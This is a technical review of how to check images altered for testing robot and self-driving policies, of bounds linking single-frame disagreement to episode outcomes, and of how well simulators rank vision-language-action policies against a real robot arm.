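Thousands of frames are too many to inspect by hand, so testers rely on automatic checks. Riccio and Tonella tested two that use a variational autoencoder trained on ordinary images. If the network redraws an image poorly, the check rejects it as unfamiliar. The checks matched human judgements on 78 percent of the images, but their errors were systematic. One test generator drew house numbers in black and white, and both checks rejected all 46 of its images that people recognised. On everyday photographs, the checks accepted every generated image, including six that people agreed showed no real object.

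Familiarity is the wrong test of whether an altered image still shows the same situation. A tester who wants to know how a policy copes with a new appearance needs images that look unfamiliar, and an image can look entirely familiar while showing the wrong situation. RoboART uses a similar measure of unfamiliarity, but to predict failure rather than to check whether the image is correct.

Vision-language models can answer more specific questions, such as whether a cup is still to the left of a plate. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, one such model's answers matched people's on 348 of 365 questions (95.3 percent) about generated pictures. On questions that depended on outside evidence, agreement rose from 68.4 to 91.5 percent when the model was given that evidence. By analogy, a tester should give the checking model the original image or the simulator's record instead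 of asking whether the altered image looks right. *GenOlympiad* also found that three such models agreed with each other more than 96 percent of the time, but models may agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement cannot replace a comparison with people.

### What image-quality scores predict

Researchers often choose between translators by general measures of image quality. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, tested whether such measures predict how a driving system behaves. They translated simulated frames with CycleGAN and with pix2pix, which learns from matched pairs, using each translator at three stages of training. They tested two driving systems, one that detected vehicles and a lane-keeping network, trained by imitation, for a small model car. Each translated frame had a matching real photograph,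 so they could compare each system's errors on the two images, one frame at a time.

The table shows how three measures of image difference correlate with the change in the driving system's error. For each measure, it gives the range of correlations across the six translators. A useful measure should have a clearly positive correlation.

| What the measure compares | Vehicle detection | Lane keeping |
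|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | −0.35 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.45 |
| Features from a general image classifier | 0.00 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| The area covered by vehicles or by road | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

Pixel differences partly predicted lane-keeping errors, but for vehicle detection, images with smaller pixel differences often led to larger errors. The most consistent measure compared only the class of object that mattered to the task. Even its highest correlation with error, 0.57, accounts for only about a third of the variation, and its lowest accounts for about 2 percent. The measure can help in choosing a translator, but it can't show that a particular frame still depicts the same situation.

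Other quality scores compare whole collections of images. The best known, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares the statistics of features from translated images with those from real ones. Its correlation with prediction error was 0.64 for lane keeping and 0.24 for vehicle detection, each calculated from only six translators. Because it doesn't compare individual images, it cannot detect a translator that swaps left and right in every image when both sides are equally common.

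### Checks that a tester can use

When the altered image comes from a simulator, the best reference is the simulator's own record of every object's position and outline. A tester can run a segmentation network, which labels each pixel by what it shows, on the altered image and compare the result with the recorded outlines. Baresi and colleagues obtained validity rates of up to 99 percent with a method that uses the simulator's record to copy the road into the new image. But an outline leaves out some things that matter, such as the colour of a traffic light.

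The network that checks the images can also fail. If it finds no road in a snowy image, the image may no longer show one, or the network may have missed a road that is still visible. Discarding all such images could remove those on which the policy would also fail, and make the policy look more robust than it is. A tester should therefore report how many images the network rejected, and have people examine some of them.

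Photographs have no record of the state, but an object detector can be run on the image before and after the change and the boxes and labels compared, as RetinaGAN does in training. This catches a deleted car or a cup that has moved a long way. It misses objects the detector wasn't trained to recognize and changes inside a box.

Translating the altered image back to the original domain and comparing the result with the original image is easy to automate. It is a weak check on its own, because a hidden pattern in the altered image can let the translator restore an object that is no longer visible. Adding faint noise or JPEG compression before translating back makes the check depend more on visible content, but it will then also flag the loss of harmless detail, such as wood grain. With or without the noise, a translator that swaps left and right will pass, because translating back reverses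 the swap.

Adding noise can also show whether a hidden pattern affects the policy. The tester adds noise of about three brightness levels to the original and translated frames, then compares how much the policy's actions change. If the noise changes a car's steering by 1 degree on original frames and by 6 degrees on translated ones, the translated frames probably contain faint detail that influences the policy. Stronger noise would disturb most policies even without a hidden pattern. This check cannot detect a visible error such as a missing car.

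Gamrian and Goldberg translated altered frames back to the original look and had the policy play from them. This tests whether the altered frames kept the information the policy needs. If the policy recovers its score, that is good evidence that they did, but a low score is ambiguous because the translation back may have caused it.

People can notice errors that nobody programmed a check for, but they are slow and disagree with each other. In Riccio and Tonella's study, pairs of assessors agreed about whether a house-number image was valid only 68 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the generator. People are also unlikely to notice that an object has moved by a few pixels, which could matter when the policy controls a gripper. They will do better if they see the original and altered images side by side and answer a specific question, such as whether every car is in the same place, rather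 than a general question about realism.

Because faulty images are more common among the failures, reviewers should sample the failures separately. If they examine 60 randomly chosen failures and find no faulty images, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the failures come from faulty images. If they find 12 faulty images, about a fifth of the reported failures probably come from faulty images rather than the policy, and the tester can reduce the failure count accordingly.

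A tester can also build a few of the altered scenes in reality. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), researchers recreated 53 rendered scenes inside a real car, with people of similar build to the simulated passengers. The tested system's performance on the rendering and on the photograph agreed in 89 percent of cases. This method checks the image's content and the system's response to it together, so a disagreement does not show which one caused it.

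## Whether agreement on single images carries over to whole episodes

Even if every altered image shows the right situation, a comparison of single frames tests only one decision at a time. A policy may act hundreds of times in an episode, and each action changes the next camera image. A robot that chooses a different action on one frame in a hundred might complete nearly every task as before or fail most of them.

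### How far small disagreements can add up

Let $\pi(a\mid o)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$ on the original image $o$, and let $o'$ be the altered image. The *total variation distance* between the two action distributions is

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid o)-\pi(a\mid o')\big|$$

If a policy goes left with probability 0.70 on the original image and 0.69 on the altered one, and otherwise goes right, the distance is 0.01.

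We can run both versions side by side and link their random choices so that they agree as often as possible. In the example, both versions could use the same random number between 0 and 1, with the first going left if it is below 0.70 and the second if it is below 0.69. They would then differ only when the number fell between 0.69 and 0.70. Such a link is called a *coupling*. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a widely used training algorithm, relies on a coupling to compare an old policy with an updated one. With the best coupling, the two versions choose the same action with probability $1-D$.

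Suppose that $D$ never exceeds $e$, and that both runs start in the same state. As long as they have taken the same actions, and chance events in the environment are linked too, they remain in the same state. At each step they agree again with probability at least $1-e$, so they stay identical for $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^T$. Identical runs have the same outcome, so the success rates on original and altered images can differ only through runs that separate:

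$$\big|R_{\mathrm{orig}}-R_{\mathrm{alt}}\big|\le 1-(1-e)^T$$

For an episode of 100 steps, the bound is about 0.10 when $e$ is 0.001 and about 0.63 when $e$ is 0.01. To guarantee a difference of at most 5 percentage points, $e$ would have to be about 0.0005, or one disagreement in 2,000 steps. No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. For example, if altered images make a robot on a ledge take a fatal step with probability 0.01 at each time step, it will fall in about 63 percent of 100-step episodes.

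The bound assumes that the dynamics and the rule for success are the same in both versions, and that $D\le e$ at every state and history the runs reach. The history matters because altering the earlier frames as well may change how a policy with memory reacts to the current one. A tester should therefore give such a policy the altered frames in order.

The tester can use an average instead of a maximum over all states, which is hard to measure. Both runs pass through the same states until their first disagreement, so the tester can estimate the chance that they diverge from the original episodes alone. If $\bar e$ is the average distance over all steps of those episodes, the success rates differ by at most $T\bar e$. The frames must come from the policy's own episodes, because a recording of a human driver may show different states.

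The bound is of little use for policies that output exact numbers. If a network steers 4.0 degrees on one image and 4.1 on the other, it never chooses the same action on both, so the distance is 1. If the policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a small shift $\delta$ in the average action gives a distance of about $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$. To keep $e$ at 0.001, the shift can be only $\sigma/400$. A tenth of a degree rarely matters on the road, but showing this requires knowing how the car and the policy respond to small errors.

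Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved a similar bound for return. They consider an adversary that picks the most harmful observation from a permitted set at every step. The policy's expected return, from any starting state, falls by at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D_{\max}$$

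Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance the adversary can cause. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bound multiplies $D_{\max}$ by about 19,800 $R_{\max}$. If rewards are never negative, the return cannot exceed 100 $R_{\max}$, so the guarantee is informative only when $D_{\max}$ is below about 0.005.

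### What happens after two runs separate

These bounds allow for the worst after a disagreement, but feedback often repairs the damage. A car that drifts to the right after one odd steering command next receives an image taken too far to the right, and steers back. *MINT* (2026), a paper on learning from data that another policy collected, contains a bound for runs that can meet again. Let $d$ be the greatest chance that two runs in the same state separate at the next step, and $\rho$ the least chance that two separated runs meet at the next step. If $u_k$ is the probability that they are in different states at step $k$, then

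$$u_{k+1}\le d\,(1-u_k)+(1-\rho)\,u_k$$

This bound levels off at $d/(d+\rho)$. If $d$ is 0.01 and $\rho$ is 0.2, the runs are in different states less than 5 percent of the time over a long episode, although the chance that they separate at least once in 100 steps may be 63 percent. Real cars never return to exactly the same state, so the model is an idealisation. The bound is also uninformative where recovery is impossible, because $\rho$ is zero once a car is stuck in a ditch.

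Disagreements also differ in how much they cost. A result that *Trust Region Policy Optimization* takes from earlier work by Kakade and Langford gives the exact change in return:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Let $\pi$ be the policy's behaviour on original images and $\pi'$ its behaviour on altered ones. The *advantage* $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, minus the return from following $\pi$ from $s$ onward. Passing a cup on the left may have the same value as passing it on the right, in which case a disagreement between $\pi$ and $\pi'$ about which side to take does not lower the return. A single-frame test that counts this disagreement the same as a turn into a wall leaves out how much each disagreement lowers the return, which is what matters most for the episode.

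Feedback can also make errors more frequent. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models a robot that moves further from familiar situations with each error, which raises its error rate by a fixed amount. If the rate starts at 1 percent and each error adds 5 percentage points, the robot errs at every step after 20 errors. The episode bound still holds, because it already treats a run as lost after its first disagreement, but there is no longer a reason to expect the gap to be much smaller than the bound. Testers can find out whether a policy recovers from its errors or compounds them only by letting its actions take effect.

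### Guarantees based on bisimulation

Another approach is to ask whether the policy's internal representation treats equivalent situations alike. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. For example, two kitchens that differ only in the pattern of their curtains are bisimilar for a robot that washes cups. Because a tiny difference in reward breaks this relation, researchers usually measure a distance instead:

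$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\big|r_i^a-r_j^a\big|+c\,W\big(P_i^a,P_j^a;d\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_i^a$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s_i$, $P_i^a$ is the distribution of next states, and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved between two states times the distance $d$ between them.

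In *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Mahajan and Zhang (2023) apply this idea to changes in the observation function. They train the policy's encoder to give the same list of numbers for a state seen from different camera angles. The distance between two states' lists should match the bisimulation distance between the states.

One of their theorems bounds the difference in return between simulated and real images. If the simulator's dynamics and rewards are exact, the bound is

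$$\big|J_{\mathrm{real}}-J_{\mathrm{sim}}\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\big|\mathbb{E}[A]\big|+\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,L\,\varepsilon_f\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_f$ is the greatest distance between the encodings of a simulated and a real image of the same state. $L$ limits how quickly the action probabilities can change as the encoding changes. $\mathbb{E}[A]$ is the average advantage of the actions the policy takes on real images, in the states it visits in simulation, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest such average for any single state. (The printed theorem omits the absolute value around $\mathbb{E}[A]$, without which the right-hand side could be negative.) Errors in the simulator's rewards or dynamics add further terms.

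The guarantees require each image to identify a single state, which fails when the robot's arm hides a cup. They also require the policy to have a known limit $L$, and Mahajan and Zhang's method needs the camera angle as an input. The theorem uses the maximum distance between encodings. A tester can measure this distance on sampled pairs of images, but a low average does not rule out a large distance in one dangerous state.

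The bounds can also be too large to be useful. Another theorem limits the error in estimated returns when all images with similar encodings count as one state. The error is at most $2(\varepsilon+\delta)/((1-\gamma)(1-c))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of each group of encodings and $\delta$ is the greatest mismatch between encoding distances and bisimulation distances. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ and $c$ are both 0.9, and $\varepsilon+\delta$ is only 0.05, the bound is 10, which is the highest return possible.

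Mahajan and Zhang tested the training method on simulated walking and running tasks with varying camera angles, and it beat two other ways of learning a representation. On one walking task, it also did better at angles of 45 degrees after training on angles up to about 34 degrees. These results suggest that the training is useful, but they don't test the bounds, because the experiments didn't measure the bounds' constants.

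### A small car and its digital twin

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a real car with a simulated one on steering, road position and failures. They used a Donkey Car, a self-driving model car at one-sixteenth scale, on an 11-metre track, and built a digital twin of both in a simulator. They tested three networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, which learn to steer by imitating a human driver. Each network had two versions, one trained on 30 laps of simulated driving and the other on 30 laps with the real car. All six versions then drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

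The simulator recorded the car's distance from the middle of the road, but the real car had no instrument to measure it. Stocco and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate the car's position from camera images. To get training data, they drove the simulated car along five paths at known distances from the middle and used CycleGAN to make the 5,362 resulting images look like real photographs. They then applied the trained network to images from the real camera.

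To check this measurement method, the researchers placed the real car by hand at the five distances and collected 6,638 images. The average error was 2.34 centimetres, or about 4 percent of the road's width, so the translated images must have preserved the car's position on the road fairly well. The researchers used CycleGAN here to help measure the real car's behaviour, not to produce the images on which the policies drove.

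In ordinary laps, the distributions of steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and reality for any of the three networks. The distributions of road position differed for all three, with a large effect for Chauffeur, a small one for DAVE-2 and a negligible one for Epoch. The real cars also made sharper and more frequent corrections. Comparing only the steering angles would have missed these differences.

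However, similar distributions of steering angles are weaker evidence than equal actions on matched frames. Two cars could steer left and right equally often over a lap but at different places. Some of the difference in road position may also come from measurement error, which affected only the real car's data.

Stocco and colleagues then altered the images while the cars drove, using 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths. They also used adversarial images, made by adding a fixed pattern designed to push the steering to one side. In total they ran 642 single laps, or 321 matched pairs. They scored each lap by severity, from 0 for no failure to 15 for leaving the track for good in the first section. The table shows how often the two severity scores in a pair agreed.

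| Disturbance | Pairs | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image corruptions | 285 | 165 (58%) | 44 (15%) | 76 (27%) |
| Adversarial images | 36 | 20 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 0 |

About 58 percent of all pairs had the same severity, but this includes pairs in which both cars failed. Success in simulation did not always carry over to the real car. Of the 86 successful simulated laps that Stocco and colleagues followed up, 25 had no successful real counterpart.

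Image corruptions did more harm on the real car mainly because it recovered less often. It failed only slightly more often than the simulated car, in 206 of the 285 laps compared with 197. But the simulated car got back on the road and finished the lap after 45 of its failures, and the real car after only 15. Comparing steering commands on single images could not have shown this difference. The type of corruption also mattered. Changes in brightness, contrast and saturation were about twice as severe on the real car as in simulation for DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, while weather effects were slightly less severe on the real car for all three networks.

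Adversarial images did less harm on the real car than in simulation, but mostly because of one network, Chauffeur. It completed 4 of 12 simulated laps without a failure and all 12 real ones. Epoch completed none in simulation and two on the real car, and DAVE-2 failed every time in both.

The researchers trained separate networks for simulation and reality, so these results do not show how one policy behaves on two kinds of image. Differences in training data, physics or the networks themselves could all have contributed to the difference in driving. The adversarial patterns also differed, because the method computes each one from a network's own training images. The study is good evidence that similar steering statistics can accompany different driving, but it cannot show how much of the difference was due to how the images looked.

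### The same network on real and simulated images

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, came much closer to isolating the effect of the images. They trained one DAVE-2 network on real camera images and ran it in four setups. In one, the real car drove on the real floor while the network received only simulated images. A tracking system measured the car's position and updated the simulated view, so the network saw different images but the car and its physics stayed the same. In another, the network received real camera images with simulated objects added.

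The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| Car and images | Easy layout | Hard layout | New room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, real images | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Real car, simulated images | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| Real car, mixed images | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulated car, simulated images | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |

In the easy layout, obstacles stood on straight stretches, where the car had time to react. Its path on simulated images stayed within about 0.4 metres of its path on real images. In the hard layout, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. There, the same car and network failed every time on simulated images, with a path 3.55 metres from the original one. The simulated images probably mattered more in the hard layout because the car had less room to recover. An average over single frames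 from both layouts would hide this difference.

Simulated images can also hide failures, as happened in the new room. The network left the road in every run on real images but never in full simulation, where the background lacked the real room's unfamiliar details. The simulated car also had different dynamics, so this comparison is less clean than the one in the hard layout. But the network also failed in all three runs on mixed images, which suggests that the real camera view was the main cause.

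These tests revise one point from *Mind the Gap!* by showing that images alone can change the outcome of an episode, even with the same network and car. However, they cover only one camera-based network on two small tracks, with at most five repetitions per layout. Lambertenghi and colleagues also did not report how much the network's steering differed on matched frames, so the tests do not show how large a disagreement on single frames was needed to change the outcome.

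### Which frames can reveal a failure

Part of the problem with single-frame tests is the choice of frames. Haq and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks often had small average steering errors in runs where the simulated car left its lane. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, suspected that averaging over the whole run hid the errors, so they examined only the three seconds before each failure. For the correct steering angle, they used the one recorded with the most similar image from the human driver's recordings.

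When single-frame errors were averaged over the whole run, a threshold of 2.5 degrees missed 11 of 18 failures for one simulated network and 9 of 18 for the other. When applied to the last three seconds, the same threshold missed two failures for the first network and none for the second. Across failed and trouble-free runs, single-frame errors agreed with the outcome in 94 and 100 percent of simulated cases, and in 83 and 86 percent of cases on the real car.

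This weakens the claim that single-frame errors are unrelated to failure, but closed-loop tests are still necessary. Stocco and colleagues had to run the car to obtain the frames, and they could select the right three seconds only by knowing when it failed. On the real car, the method also raised false alarms in 4 and 5 of 18 trouble-free cases, some because the network steered earlier or more sharply than the human but still drove safely.

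Recent work on full driving systems supports the same caution. In *Lao Siji* (2026), the version trained longer on recorded driving had the lowest error against recorded paths among related versions, but also the largest increase in closed-loop runs that scored zero because of a failure that was the system's own fault. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives one reason for such reversals, which is that recordings show the situations a human driver reached, while a closed-loop test shows those the policy reaches itself. The rankings of robot policies by action error in SIMPLER had the same weakness.

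A better open-loop measure can predict closed-loop performance more accurately. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for driving systems. Across seven systems, distance from a human's path predicted closed-loop scores poorly, with a reported rank correlation of −0.36 (−0.14 when calculated from the printed scores). A perfect correlation would be −1, because a smaller distance is better. A different measure, which checks whether a planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But it ranked one cautious system third, although the system came fifth in closed-loop driving, which penalized excessive slowness.

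The network's own uncertainty can also help predict closed-loop results. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even weaker link between recorded-image errors and closed-loop results than earlier studies had, but a measure based on uncertainty improved the correlation by more than 13 percent. In *Mind the Gap!*, repeating on the real car only the successful simulated laps with above-median uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 hidden failures with about half the real runs. A tester can therefore use uncertainty on single frames to decide which episodes to run first, as long as they also run some low-uncertainty episodes to find out what the selection misses.

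## Whether agreement found for some policies and changes holds for others

Suppose a simulator has ranked five robot policies correctly under changes in lighting, and a developer now wants to use it to judge a sixth policy or to predict whether a patterned tablecloth will worsen performance. Nobody has compared the simulator with reality in either case, so the developer has to assume that the earlier agreement carries over. The most direct evidence on that assumption comes from *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026), which compares the same policies in three simulators and on a real robot arm.

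### The same policies in three simulators

The researchers tested five vision-language-action policies, all trained by imitation: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7. The nine tabletop tasks included picking up, rotating, opening and closing objects. The researchers altered the scene's appearance (blur, contrast and lighting), moved the objects, reworded the instruction, or replaced the object to be handled with an unfamiliar one. Only the changes in appearance are visual domain shifts, but the others help show whether agreement depends on the kind of change. Each combination of policy, task and condition had 20 simulated runs and 5 real ones, for totals of 11,800 and 1,115.

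The three simulators were SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and one from *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025). VLA-Arena is a benchmark of 170 tasks. According to *LoopVLA* (2026), it covers safety, distractions, new combinations of tasks and long sequences of actions. The simulator from *REALM* has detailed graphics and a simulated arm that Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues tuned to follow the recorded movements of a real one.

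The table shows each simulator's Spearman correlation with the real ranking, followed by its MMRV.

| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.0 / 0.188 | 0.7 / 0.102 | 0.6 / 0.046 |
| Positions of objects | 0.8 / 0.016 | 0.3 / 0.056 | 0.9 / 0.008 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 / 0.000 | 0.2 / 0.226 | 0.6 / 0.042 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.5 / 0.035 | not tested | 0.7 / 0.023 |
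| Average | 0.575 / 0.060 | 0.400 / 0.128 | 0.700 / 0.030 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real-arm ranking exactly when the instructions were reworded, but was unrelated to it when the visual appearance changed. It placed π0-FAST second under visual changes, although that policy came last on the real arm. Checking VLA-Arena only with reworded instructions would not have revealed this mismatch.

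Under visual changes, SIMPLER had a slightly higher rank correlation than REALM, but its ranking errors were larger. It ranked GR00T N1.6 above π0.5, although its MMRV implies that π0.5 was actually better by at least about 17 points. Any two policies that REALM ranked in the wrong order differed by at most about 12 points.

In the newer comparison, SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation was 0.402, compared with 0.924 for the six older policies in its original tests. Jain and colleagues also note that SIMPLER does not track recent general-purpose policies well. However, the robot, the tasks and the changes also differed, so the new policies may not be the cause of the lower correlation.

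A smaller experiment gives a more hopeful result about new objects. In REALM, the researchers replaced the banana in one task with corn, a zucchini, a hotdog, a carrot and a cucumber, and briefly fine-tuned the policies for each. Success rates changed, but the policies' ranking did not. They conclude that a simulator's fidelity matters more than the choice of object. However, the experiment covered only one task and five similarly shaped objects, and a ranking that stays stable in a simulator can still be wrong.

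### Failing under the same kinds of change

A developer who wants to fix a policy needs to know which kind of change hurts it most. *A Practical Recipe* therefore includes a measure of relative sensitivity. If $S_{m,d}$ is the success rate of policy $m$ under change $d$, its sensitivity to that change is

$$I_{m,d}=\frac{\max_{d'}S_{m,d'}-S_{m,d}}{\max_{d'}S_{m,d'}-\min_{d'}S_{m,d'}}$$

For each policy, the least harmful change has a sensitivity of 0 and the most harmful has a sensitivity of 1. For example, if a policy succeeds 60 percent of the time after a change in appearance, 50 percent after rewording, 40 percent after the objects move and 20 percent with unfamiliar objects, its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the average sensitivities over the five policies.

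| Where tested | Appearance | Wording | Positions | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 0.008 | 0.241 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.473 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.340 | 0.670 | not tested |

Only REALM ranked all four kinds of change by harm in the same order as the real arm. In VLA-Arena, moved objects hurt every policy most, but in reality unfamiliar objects were worse. In SIMPLER, changes in appearance did considerable harm, but on the real arm they almost always did the least. The simulator that ranked the policies most accurately also best predicted what made them fail, and the researchers propose this as a general rule. However, with only three simulators, two unrelated orderings would match by chance one time in six.

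Across all policies and changes, REALM's sensitivities had a Pearson correlation of 0.875 with the real ones. The 20 numbers compared are not independent, because the formula gives every policy one 0 and one 1. If a simulator correctly identifies the mildest and the most harmful change for each policy, half of the numbers match automatically. The formula also discards the size of the effects, so a policy whose success rates range from 50 to 52 percent gets the same 0 and 1 as one whose rates range from 10 to 90 percent.

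The low sensitivity to appearance may not hold for other visual changes. Sedlacek and colleagues compared 15 kinds of change in REALM and found that blur, contrast and lighting had the least effect. Moving the camera had the eighth-largest effect, and adding distracting objects had the third-largest. *A Practical Recipe* used blur, contrast and lighting as its visual changes, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of a new camera position.

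### What a correlation over five policies can establish

Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways. If a simulator's ranking had nothing to do with reality, each order would be equally likely. With five policies and no ties, the Spearman correlation simplifies to

$$\rho=1-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{5}d_i^2$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks. Counting the orders gives exact probabilities:

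$$P(\rho\ge0.7)=\frac{14}{120}\approx0.12,\qquad P(\rho\ge0.9)=\frac{5}{120}\approx0.04$$

A useless simulator would match SIMPLER's correlation of 0.7 under visual changes about one time in eight. A correlation of 0.9 is better evidence, but the comparison produced 11 correlations. If all 11 were independent and came from useless simulators, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one reached 0.9.

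None of the 11 correlations is negative, so the results as a whole look better than luck. But the correlations are not independent, because REALM ranked the policies in exactly the same order for three of the four kinds of change. Its average of 0.7 therefore largely reflects one ranking compared with four real ones.

The real ranking is uncertain too. Five runs on each of nine tasks give about 45 real runs per policy and kind of change. For policies that succeed about half the time, the standard error is up to 7.5 points for each measured success rate and up to 10.5 points for the difference between two of them. Under changes in position, REALM's ranking differed from the real one only in swapping π0 and GR00T N1.7. Its MMRV implies that their real success rates differed by about 2 points, or roughly one success in 45 runs.

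This noise can make a good simulator look mediocre. If the five policies had true success rates of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent, even a simulator that reproduced those rates exactly would have an average rank correlation of only about 0.7 with the results of 45 real runs per policy. If the true rates were 10 points apart, the average would be about 0.9.

The gap between SIMPLER's 0.7 and REALM's 0.6 under visual changes therefore means very little, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking could produce it. VLA-Arena's failure is harder to dismiss because it ranked π0-FAST above GR00T N1.7, although its MMRV implies that GR00T N1.7 was actually better by at least 23 points, more than twice the standard error.

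### Fine-tuning a policy before testing it

*A Practical Recipe* also tried to improve REALM's agreement with reality by changing the policies, training each one on a few demonstrations of the tasks collected in the simulator. The average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real sensitivities rose from 0.875 to 0.970. The gain in rank correlation is equivalent to correcting seven swaps of neighbouring policies across four rankings, which is encouraging but could be partly luck.

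The researchers trained the policies on 5, 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, and the simulator's scores agreed best with real results after 10. Training on 20 made the simulator a worse guide to weak points. The researchers suspect that these policies had learned the simulated tasks so closely that they hardly reacted to changes such as new wording. The researchers found the best amount by comparing the scores with real results, which a developer with a new policy would not yet have.

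One reading is that a policy trained on real images may fail in a simulator just because the rendering is unfamiliar, and fine-tuning on a few demonstrations lets it show what it can already do. Two results support this. Some of the π policies became worse at stacking cubes after fine-tuning, even though overall agreement with reality improved, so the benefit did not come simply from higher scores. And when Jain and colleagues added demonstrations of the test tasks to their training data from other scenes, the correlation hardly changed, so the policies did not need to practise the test tasks to be ranked well.

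The other reading is that the developer tests a different policy from the one that will be used. Fine-tuning changes the network, and some policies may adapt to a simulator faster than others, in which case the test partly measures how quickly they adapt. In an extreme case, Jain and colleagues trained policies for 50,000 steps on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, compared with 1,000 on their own simulator. Nearly all of the policies then succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of LIBERO episodes, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to excellent.

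For visual tests, the main worry is that fine-tuning makes the policy more tolerant of changes such as new lighting. A developer can check this by running the original and fine-tuned policies on the real robot, with and without the visual changes. If they perform alike, the fine-tuned policy is a fair substitute for the original. If the fine-tuned policy handles the changes better, its simulated scores will overstate the original's robustness.

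### Higher correlations from other simulators

Agreement was much closer in several other comparisons. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. For picking up objects, scores in simulation had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with real scores. The real scores came from 752 picking trials in RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories test policies on their own robots. The simulated and real trials were not matched, so the agreement did not depend on copying particular rooms. For opening and closing things, the correlations were also positive but much less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

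The gap between policies in MolmoSpaces also depended on how the instructions were worded. π0 trailed π0.5 by 14 percentage points with some wordings of the picking task, but by no more than 1 point with wordings that were common in the policies' training data. A high correlation measured with one set of instructions may therefore not hold for another.

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on five general tasks. Over all eight tasks, including three that required precision, the correlation was 0.74 for success and 0.84 for a score that gives credit for partial progress. These correlations are across tasks for a single policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, which the company had fine-tuned on real demonstrations. They show that the simulator could be used to identify which tasks were hard for that policy, but not that it could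 be used to identify the better of two policies.

The videos show why the agreement might not hold for another policy. Wall-OSS-0.5 put a spoon in a bowl in every real trial and in 80 percent of simulated ones. It picked up the spoon on the first attempt on the real robot but typically needed many attempts in the simulator. In another task, placing a pair of glasses on a shelf, a failed attempt could fold the legs and leave the policy in a situation it had never encountered. It succeeded at that task 70 percent of the time in reality and never in the simulator. A policy that is equally good on the real robot but does not retry might also fail the simulated spoon task.

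Policies differ in how often they close and reopen the gripper before succeeding. In Kim and colleagues' picking tests, π0 did so an average of 4.6 times and π0-FAST 2.0 times.

### How a wide range of ability raises the correlation

A high correlation can also result from the choice of policies. Suppose each test score equals the policy's real success rate plus an unrelated error. If $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the real rates and $\sigma_e$ that of the errors, the Pearson correlation is about

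$$r=\frac{\sigma_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the policies range from very poor to excellent, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.95. If the policies are similar in quality, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45.

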